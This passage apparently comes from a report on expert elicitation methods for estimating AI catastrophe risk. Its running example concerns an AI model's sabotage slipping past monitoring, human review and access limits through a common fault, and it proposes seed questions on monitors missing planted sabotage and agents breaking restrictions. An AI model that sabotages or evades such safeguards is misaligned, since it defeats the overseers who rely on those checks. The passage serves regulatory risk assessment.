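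To compare experts, the analyst stretches every range to the same confidence, say 90 percent. If an expert gave a range with 60 percent confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5. On an ordinary scale, this would make the lower end negative here, so the analyst uses a logarithmic scale, which gives a range of roughly 1 in 3,200 to 1 in 9. The stretching is only a rule of thumb, but a regulator who was about to rely on "1 in 100" should know the range is that wide.

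The experts see each other's figures only after each has answered alone. The facilitator then asks those who gave the highest and lowest figures to explain their reasons. Their explanations may reveal, for example, that one of them assumed two people must approve every use of an administrator account. Each expert then privately revises their figure or keeps it.

How analysts combine the experts' answers can change the result more than any earlier step. Suppose five experts put the probability of the common cause at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500, 1 in 200 and 1 in 5. The median is 1 in 500, but the mean is about 1 in 24 because the last expert's answer makes up 96 percent of the sum. With a 1 in 10 chance of an attempt, the median leads to an annual risk of about 1 in 3,300 and the mean to about 1 in 230. The mean makes sense if each expert is equally likely to be right. The median limits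 the effect of a single extreme answer, which is useful if that answer is a mistake but harmful if that expert has recognised a real danger the others missed. Analysts should therefore choose the rule, and give their reasons, before they know what result each rule would produce.

The record should include each expert's first and final probabilities, the reasons and evidence for them, and how the probabilities were combined, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation.

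### What the main protocols are meant to prevent

Three widely used protocols arrange these steps differently.

| Protocol | How experts exchange views | Where the final figure comes from | Error it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | In writing and anonymously, over several rounds | The average or median of the last round | Deference to senior or forceful colleagues |
| Sheffield | In a meeting with a facilitator, after private estimates | A single distribution that the group agrees on | Averaging figures that rest on misunderstandings |
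| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | In a discussion between two rounds of private estimates | A mathematical combination of the second estimates | Ambiguous questions and pressure to agree |

Delphi is the easiest of the three to run with hundreds of people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) chose it for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* partly because repeated rounds remove disagreement caused by misread definitions or hasty reasoning. Anonymity hides participants' rank, but they still see where the majority stands and may drift towards it. Reading someone's written comments is also less informative than asking them what they meant.

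In the Sheffield method, the facilitator asks the group to agree on the probability distribution an impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. Experts can accept that distribution without giving up their own views. The method depends heavily on the facilitator, because a persuasive speaker can sway the group's judgment of what the observer would believe. IDEA limits this danger by having experts estimate privately again after the discussion and combining these estimates with a formula. Some users weight the experts equally, and others weight them by their scores on questions with known answers.

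IDEA or Sheffield would suit the common-cause question better than Delphi, because that question needs a few specialists and a lot of explanation. Delphi suits a survey of many risks. No protocol can correct for a panel that lacks an important point of view.

### Two earthquake studies of the same reactors

Formal expert panels became prominent in American reactor regulation with NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents at five nuclear plants. Neither experiments nor computer codes could settle some of the study's questions about how a badly damaged reactor would behave. Analysts therefore trained panels of specialists, elicited their probabilities, recorded each specialist's judgements and reasons, and averaged the probabilities with equal weights.

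A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. Such estimates are difficult in the eastern United States, where large earthquakes are so rare that scientists do not fully understand what causes them, and well-informed experts interpret the same sparse data differently.

At the end of the 1980s, two groups assessed earthquake hazard for nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, covered 69 sites, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same ones. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) describes how the two groups' procedures differed. Livermore questioned its experts individually about the sources of earthquakes and how the shaking travels, then combined their answers.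 EPRI grouped earth scientists into teams to judge the sources, while its own analysts chose and weighted the models of ground motion.

For most sites, the two studies' mean hazard curves differed greatly, although the medians were much closer. One extreme input can cause this pattern, as the fifth expert's did in the safeguard example. The gap affected policy, and several follow-up studies failed to explain it fully. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then jointly funded SSHAC, a seven-member committee that began work in 1993.

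The committee is best known for concluding that such differences come from procedure rather than from earth science. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. Budnitz and colleagues decided against a forensic examination of the two studies and acknowledged that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation for the gap. Their conclusion was an expert judgement based on studying many such projects, and nobody tested it by rerunning one study under the other's procedure.

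In their summary *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) reported that some earlier projects had fixed the rule for combining answers in advance and kept to it whatever happened. Experts had acted as advocates and judges at the same time and had met too rarely, and nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result. In one study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale, which means total destruction, would strike throughout the north-eastern states.

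On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that expert a fifth of the total weight. Budnitz and colleagues proposed asking the panel how many of the field's other specialists would agree with the expert. If the panel says none out of a hundred would, the expert's weight falls to 1 in 100. Giving the fifth expert in the safeguard example that weight would lower the mean from 1 in 24 to about 1 in 240.

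The reasoning is sound if the panel is a sample of a larger community, but it gives a lone expert who happens to be right very little influence. The committee therefore applied the label "outlier" only to dissenting experts who could not support their view with data or reasoning that the others found solid. Earthquake experts can argue from catalogues and recordings. On the chance that a future AI model will defeat its safeguards, all sides have so little data that anyone who disagrees with the majority could easily be labelled an outlier.

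### Whose views the result should represent

Budnitz and colleagues distinguished four kinds of consensus. Experts may all believe in the same model, all hold the same probability distribution, agree that a certain distribution represents the panel as a group, or agree that it represents the scientific community as a whole. SSHAC aimed for the last of these, because people who disagree about the science can often still agree on how divided their field is.

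The official goal was to represent the "center, body, and range" of views that the informed technical community would hold. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range marks its limits. "Informed" referred to the views that outside experts would hold if they had studied the same database and taken part in the same discussions. Many readers missed this and took the process for an opinion poll. In 2012 the NRC reworded the goal, replacing the community's views with "technically defensible interpretations".

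The change matters for AI because opinion surveys are plentiful there, and a survey counts a view because people hold it. Under the newer wording, evaluators must exclude any interpretation they find indefensible, however many people hold it. The NRC tells them not to keep it with a tiny weight for appearances' sake. This gives the evaluators a lot of power, so the study must record every exclusion and the reason for it.

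The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether a study has captured the right range, so confidence has to come from the procedure and from the reviewers who watched it. SSHAC's criterion for success was that independent groups using its method would obtain results that overlap within their uncertainty bands. This tests only consistency, so two groups could meet the criterion and both be wrong. It is also easy to meet when the bands are wide.

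### Four levels of study and a panel that watches

Not every question deserves a million-dollar study, so the committee defined four levels. The table follows the current version of the rules.

| Level | Who builds the model | Contact with outside experts | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A small team | None required, as the team works from the literature | At least two, who comment as the work proceeds |
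| 2 | A small team, or one for each main topic | Calls, meetings or emails, which the team documents and the experts confirm | Two or more, who also comment on a preliminary model |
| 3 | A team of five or more | Workshops on the data and on rival models | Ideally five, who attend all the workshops |
| 4 | Several experts or teams, who each build a model for a facilitator to combine | The same workshops | The same as at Level 3 |

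Cost and effort increase most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 3 study has three workshops. The team identifies the important issues and data at the first, hears proponents defend rival models under questioning at the second, and defends its own preliminary model at the third. The NRC considers Levels 3 and 4 equally reassuring to a regulator. A higher level makes the team more likely to hear every serious view, but it does not make geological hazards easier to predict.

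Every level needs a participatory review panel, which follows the study from the start. Reviewers who join at the end may find a missing hypothesis too late to fix it without repeating most of the work. In a Level 3 study, the panel reviews the plan, sends written comments after each workshop, has a member observe the team's working meetings, and questions the team directly at the third workshop. It checks both the technical reasoning and the procedure. Its members judge whether the team has justified the model, even if they disagree with it. At the end, they state in a closure letter whether the study met the requirements, though the regulator can still reject the result.

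Reviewers who have advised a team throughout may find it hard to condemn the product, and the NRC warns them against being drawn into the assessments themselves. A National Academies panel that reviewed the committee's report thought its most important message was the value of choosing experts wisely and running their discussions skilfully. Reviewers can confirm in a closure letter that the workshops took place, but it is harder for them to certify the quality of those workshops.

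The seismic procedure would need changes for AI because SSHAC hoped that its results would remain stable for five to ten years, whereas a developer may replace a frontier model within months. The NRC's rules for updating offer one solution. When new evidence appears, a team carries out a small Level 1 study, compares it with the existing study, and decides whether to keep, revise or replace the old result. An AI regulator could similarly commission one large study of how safeguards fail and a small one for each new model.

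### Two large elicitations about AI

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and asked about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The exception was one question about their overall concerns. After each of the first two rounds, participants saw the spread of answers and the anonymous reasons behind them. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

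For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. If governments and organisations took no further measures against AI risks, participants put the probability of a catastrophe at 10 percent or more, on average, for 18 of the 24 risks. Their average estimate was 21.5 percent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0 percent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" measures, both estimates fell to about 12 percent, and the estimates for all 24 risks were still at least 5 percent.

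The team's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that 18 risk areas "carry" at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. In the paper itself, Saeri and colleagues more cautiously describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The 95 percent interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, comes from resampling the participants' answers, so it indicates how much the average would vary with a different sample of similar experts. The true probability could lie well outside that interval.

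The other elicitation asked about far worse outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth wave of a recurring survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The participants were AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would die by its end. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe.

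| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. An overall figure also requires an estimate of how likely each scenario is. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the overall figure for 2030 would be 0.17 percent with a 10 percent chance of rapid progress and 0.54 percent with an even chance.

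### How definitions change the answer

The Delphi study estimated a 21.5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, while the forecasting survey estimated 0.08 percent. The experts may disagree much less than these figures suggest, because the surveys defined catastrophe differently. The forecasting survey's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people. That is more than 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths, and the Delphi study also counted financial and intangible harm. The Delphi study also reported means, while the forecasting survey reported medians.

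Even a threshold stated in dollars needs careful definition. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already seemed to cause more damage than that each year. The question should also specify whether losses add up over time. In the forecasting survey, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even with slow AI progress. Such losses would add up to more than $100 billion before 2030 without any single event that most people would call a catastrophe.

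Forecasters can also interpret phrases such as "AI-related" differently. Some told the Forecasting Research Institute that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the non-AI routes as separate and substantial. The two groups could agree on the chance of a pandemic and still give different probabilities for an AI-related one.

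A question in the same survey is closer to the regulator's. It concerns an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurs, will come by 2031, which implies about 15 percent by that date. This is far above 1 in 10,000 a year, but the question covers all AI systems and many causes, including errors in critical infrastructure and military systems. The regulator's claim concerns two models acting against their developers' intentions, so the survey neither supports nor refutes it.

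Combining separate estimates for each risk can misstate the total risk. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask for the joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap. For example, an AI-assisted bioweapon fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. An elicitation meant to support a decision about total risk should also ask experts for the total, and return to them if their separate estimates are inconsistent with it.

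### Who answers, and what they have already seen

The results of both surveys depend on who agreed to take part. The Delphi team invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Suppose half of a field puts a risk at 2 percent and half at 20 percent, and the worried half is twice as likely to respond. The average estimate then rises from 11 to 14 percent, and further rounds with the same people will not bring it down. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and add that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. In long-range exercises such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists have tended to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

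A regulator assembling a small panel can improve on an open call by listing the main schools of thought, recruiting from each, and recording who declined and why. It can also ask the sceptics and the alarmed to nominate each other's strongest representatives.

The response format can also skew the estimates. People who divide points among categories tend to favour equal shares, a bias psychologists call partition dependence. With five levels of harm, an equal share is 20 percent, close to the highest catastrophic probabilities in the Delphi study. This may be a coincidence, which could be tested by giving some participants a different set of categories.

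Earlier answers are also anchors. To save time, the Delphi team filled in each participant's previous ratings at the start of the next round, so the easiest choice was to leave them unchanged. The team described the "pragmatic" measures only briefly, because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might also have anchored the answers. As a result, participants may have imagined quite different policies.

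Published figures are the hardest anchors to remove. Experts who assess an Anthropic model today probably know the company's own rating of "low". Seismologists have the same problem with earlier studies of a site and with the shaking that a reactor's design can withstand. The NRC therefore suggests showing early results only relative to a base case set to 1, so that evaluators can see which inputs matter without learning the estimated hazard level.

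In this format, the sensitivity results for the safeguard example would be 1.09 for doubling one safeguard's failure rate and 1.91 for doubling the probability of the common cause. Experts can tell from these numbers where to concentrate, but not whether their answers will put the model above or below the regulator's limit.

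## Scoring experts on questions that have answers

The regulator now has five experts' probabilities for the common cause, ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5, and no outcome to compare them with. It can still measure each expert's calibration by asking a set of seed questions, which are questions whose answers the assessor knows or will soon know but the expert does not.

If the fifth expert does badly on the seed questions and loses all influence, the mean falls from about 1 in 24 to 1 in 444. If only the fifth expert does well, the mean rises to 1 in 5.

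### Cooke's classical model

Most of the evidence about seed questions comes from the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Experts answer each question with three values, as Cooke explains in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*. Asked how many of 300 planted sabotage attempts a monitoring system will miss, an expert might answer 12, 30 and 60. The expert would then be giving a 5 percent chance that the true number is 12 or lower, a 50 percent chance that it is 30 or lower and a 95 percent chance that it is 60 or lower.

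The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert will find 5 percent of the true values in the lowest bin, 45 percent in each of the middle bins and 5 percent in the highest. For 20 questions, that means counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. The analyst compares the actual counts with these using a likelihood-ratio statistic:

2*N* × [*s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)]

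*N* is the number of questions, and *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the shares of true values in the four bins. The statistic is zero if these shares match the expected ones and grows as they diverge. If the 20 true values split 5, 5, 5, 5, every share is 0.25 and the statistic is 40 × (0.5 ln 5 − 0.5 ln 1.8), or 20.4.

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins because the shares must add up to 1.

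| True values in the four bins | Outside the expert's 90% range | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 of 20 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 of 20 | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |
| 1, 3, 15, 1 | 2 of 20 | 8.7 | 0.03 |

The expert in the last row gave ranges of the right width but usually guessed too low, which also lowers the score.

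Small differences between good scores mean little. A perfectly calibrated expert can score anywhere from 0 to 1 and will average about 0.5, so 0.7 is hardly better than 0.4, but 0.0001 is a clear sign of poor calibration. With ten questions, the usual number, nobody can score above 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each outer bin. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, acknowledge that the chi-square approximation is not very good with so few questions and can detect only large differences between experts. Such differences are common, however.

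Two experts can be equally well calibrated while one gives much narrower ranges, which are more useful. The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and widens it slightly at both ends. The score is the sum over the four bins of *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *p* is the bin's probability (0.05 or 0.45) and *r* is the share of the interval that the bin covers. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores 1.15.

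An expert's weight is the calibration score times the average information score. If the first of those experts had a calibration score of 0.62 and the second 0.006, their weights would be 0.34 and 0.007, so the first would have about 50 times as much influence despite giving wider ranges. Experts' calibration scores differ by factors of thousands and their information scores by small factors, so calibration nearly always determines the weights.

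The method also sets a cut-off, and experts who score below it get zero weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the weighted panel, scored as a single expert, the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke includes the cut-off so that experts can maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they believe.

Finally, the analyst averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. Averaging the end points of their ranges is easier but gives misleading results. If one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely.

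The regulator needs to reword its question about the common cause before using this method, because the model works with quantities and the regulator has asked for the probability of one event. It could instead ask, "In 1,000 serious attempts at sabotage, how many times would one fault defeat all three safeguards?" Nobody will run that experiment, but experts can give 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates of its result.

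### Evidence that the weights help

Panels can rarely learn the answers to the questions they met to discuss, so researchers test the weights on seed questions they hold back. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) did this for 33 professional studies on subjects such as volcanoes, airport safety and invasive carp. They set the weights using 80 percent of a study's seed questions, scored the weighted panel on the rest, and repeated this for every split of that size. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If weighting made no difference, a result at least that good would occur about one time in 1,000.

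*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of the studies. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below the conventional threshold of 0.05, even though the questions were about their own fields.

The weighted panels won because their ranges were narrower. Their calibration was modestly worse, with an average score of 0.43 on the held-back questions against 0.54 for panels with equal weights. Both scores are close to what a perfectly calibrated expert would average. But a regulator that mainly fears underestimating a catastrophe may prefer the wider ranges of the equal-weight panels, and for that purpose weighting has a smaller advantage than the 42 wins suggest.

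In a different test, Cooke and colleagues checked whether some experts are better than others or were just lucky. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the panel's members 1,000 times to create panels of imaginary experts. If luck explained the differences between experts, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95 percent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimated that luck alone might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

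Within a single study, an expert's weight can depend heavily on which seed questions are used to set it. A 2018 panel on melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these versions, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues therefore say that the evidence validates the method but not a specific set of weights.

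### Objections to the model

In a 2008 comment on Cooke's classical method, Clemen asked whether the weights still help on new questions, and whether they give experts a reason to answer each question honestly. To test the first point, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five.

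Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, argued that removing a question favours the experts who got it wrong, because their mistake no longer counts against them. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin to which one expert gives an 80 percent chance of heads and another gives 20 percent. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the experts get equal weight and together give each side 50 percent. If the analyst removes one tail, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the panel gives the missing tail a 32 percent chance. If the analyst removes a head instead, the panel gives that head a 32 percent chance. Repeating this for all ten tosses makes the weighted panel's predictions look nearly 90 times worse than they should.

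Cooke instead split each of 13 studies' seed questions into halves, and weights from one half beat equal weights on the other half in 20 of 26 comparisons. The reply gives the probability of at least 20 wins by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of at least 21. The correct figure is 0.0047, which assumes that the two comparisons from each panel are independent. The result still supports the conclusion, though somewhat less strongly.

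Cooke helped write all three of the favourable comparisons described so far, so other researchers' results are important. Colson and Cooke review several. Lin and Cheng, who also removed one question at a time, found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies and found a significant advantage. The evidence favours performance weights overall, but the size of the advantage depends on the test.

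Clemen's question about honesty is harder to answer, because the classical model scores a set of answers as a whole. An expert who knows nothing about 20 questions could give enormous ranges for 18 of them, with nine medians absurdly high and nine absurdly low, then set one of the remaining ranges entirely above the true value and the other entirely below it. The counts would be 1, 9, 9 and 1, which gives a perfect calibration score even though none of the answers is honest. Reviewers who read the expert's reasons would probably notice, but an expert employed by the developer has a motive to try something subtler.

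Cooke replied that scoring questions one by one has its own problems. Suppose two forecasters each predict rain for 1,000 days, giving 100 days a 5 percent chance, another 100 days a 15 percent chance, and so on up to 95 percent. For the first forecaster, it rains exactly as often as predicted in every group. For the second, it never rains on the days given less than 50 percent and always rains on the others. A common rule scores each day separately, with 1 as the best possible score, and gives the first forecaster 0.665 and the second 0.835.

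Cooke's preference for calibration suits risk assessment because an analyst who multiplies probabilities in an event tree needs those numbers to be right. That analyst would do better with the first forecaster, although someone deciding whether to take an umbrella would do better with the second.

No weighting method can correct an error that the whole panel makes. In the ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke found that differences between questions explained 55 percent of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained less than 2 percent. On one question, the true value was near or above the 95th percentile for 18 of the 20 experts, so almost any choice of weights would have produced a bad answer.

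### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Panels that use the classical model have mostly assessed volcanoes, diseases and machinery. For AI catastrophes, the closest thing to a scored panel is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI or another threat. They went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written explanations in teams, and could win prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

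Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median probabilities. Catastrophe means that at least a tenth of humanity dies, as in the institute's 2026 survey, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
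| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters', and their probability for 2030 was 35 times as high. If the regulator had to choose which group to believe, the choice would matter more than most of the technical details of its risk model.

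Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions because a wrong forecast about 2100 would not embarrass anyone soon.

Most of the disagreement between the groups was about what powerful AI would do rather than when it would arrive. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 percent to 6 percent, so the ratio between them fell only from about nine to six.

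### What the first answers revealed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

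| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. Multiplying these ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but only if the four questions are independent. All four depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one question asked four times, and the evidence for the experts is much weaker.

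Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions make poor seed questions because an expert can do well on them without understanding the subject.

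### Scoring without an answer

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy arrives so slowly. The organisers could not wait until 2050 or 2100 to score forecasts, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores.

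In its simplest form, reciprocal scoring uses two groups that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median. If I expect the other group to be careful and well informed, I can best predict its median by thinking carefully about the evidence myself. Everyone then has a reason to think hard about the question, even though nobody knows the answer.

This works only if both groups expect careful thought to lead to the truth. Suppose the true probability of the common cause is 1 in 20, but everyone has read a flawed report that puts it at 1 in 1,000. An expert who has found the flaw will still score best by predicting that the others will say 1 in 1,000. The tournament let such experts record their own view separately, but rewarded them only for predicting what others believed.

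The tournament's reciprocal scores are hard to interpret. Participants with high scores tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe. Among AI experts, the median for 2100 was 12 percent overall but 3 percent for the top fifth, which had only five members. If reciprocal scores indicate accuracy, this is a reason to believe the lower figures. But Hadshar reports that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may have scored higher because they already knew each other's opinions.

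Drazen Prelec proposed another method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. It rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each one. The score for an answer is ln(*x*/*y*), where *x* is the share who chose it and *y* is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

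The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who has seen signs of a common fault will give a higher estimate of how many colleagues have seen them than someone who has not. If respondents share the same prior beliefs and update them correctly, each one expects to score best by answering honestly.

Suppose the regulator asks 100 experts whether the common cause has a probability above 1 in 100. Thirty say yes, but on average the experts predicted that 20 percent would. "Yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The method therefore picks the minority's answer, which is an advantage over a simple vote if those 30 experts know something the others do not.

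A flawed report can reverse this. If many experts have read it without realising how widely it circulated, 90 might say no while the predictions still average 80 percent. "No" now scores 0.12 and "yes" −0.69, even if the true probability is 1 in 20. The formula uses only answers and predictions, so if those stay the same, the true probability has no effect on anyone's score. The same is true of reciprocal scoring. Both methods can encourage effort and honesty, but neither can detect a mistake that most participants share.

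### Whether short-run skill carries over to catastrophes

Real seed questions measure experts' accuracy, but on something other than the risk being estimated. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, so giving more weight to the accurate short-run forecasters would have changed the long-run estimates very little. This finding does not test whether skill carries over, because nobody knows yet whose long-run forecasts are right.

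This may be partly because short-run questions do not cover the main disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that people with strong concerns about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Two experts can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree completely about whether a highly capable model would act against its developers.

Ordinary seed questions also barely measure how well experts estimate the probability of rare events. The classical model checks experts' 5 and 95 percent values, and an expert can set these well but still be unable to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000. Suppose two experts assess the same 100 unlikely events, and one puts each at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 1,000. If none of the events occurs, that result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one, and if one occurs,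 it is about 4 times as likely under the higher figure. The regulator would need hundreds of independent questions to determine reliably which expert is more accurate.

Seed scores are therefore most useful for the links in a risk model that resemble the seed questions. An expert who repeatedly misjudges how often ordinary faults get past two safeguards should be given less weight when estimating how often one gets past three. Judging the two-safeguard rate well is weaker evidence that an expert will judge the three-safeguard rate well, because the worst common causes may not appear in ordinary failures.

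### Seed questions a regulator could use

Researchers have looked for short-run questions that bear on long-run AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their probability of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own probability of extinction. Multiplying the size of each possible change by its likelihood measures how informative a question's answer should be, on average.

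Among the questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. But the most informative question overall, about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and meets an ineffectual response, runs until 2050. So does another, about whether developers will have to disable an AI system worth more than $5 million because it has sought power. Both describe good warning signs, but a regulator cannot use them to score a panel this month. The ranking is also provisional because it comes from only eight forecasters.

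A better source is existing data that the experts have not seen. Cooke and colleagues recommend starting with the experiment that nobody can run and looking for similar, unpublished measurements. For the safeguard example, the questions might look like these.

| Part of the risk model | Possible seed question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | In 10,000 randomly chosen agent tasks, how many times did the AI model break an explicit restriction? | An outside audit of company logs |
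| Monitoring | Of the next 300 planted sabotage attempts, how many will monitoring miss? | A test within weeks |
| Failures that go together | What percentage of the attempts that monitoring misses will human reviewers also miss? | The same test |
| Access limits | How many hours will hired attackers need to get past the access limits? | A security exercise |
| Common cause | How many accounts could switch off monitoring without a second person's approval last month? | Access records |
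| Common cause | In what percentage of major cloud outages last year did one fault also disable the backup? | Providers' incident reports |

The question about human reviewers is especially valuable because it tests whether experts recognize that safeguards can fail together. An expert who expects reviewers to do as well after monitoring has failed as they do overall has overlooked this dependence, which accounts for most of the risk in the safeguard example.

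Somebody other than the developer should choose the questions and hold the answers. Otherwise the developer could favour topics its staff do well on, or staff could have seen the results. The regulator should also avoid a set of questions that all depend on the same cause, as the four AI results did, because 20 such questions contain much less information than the calibration formula assumes. It should first try the two simple rules on the questions and discard most of those that "no change" answers well.

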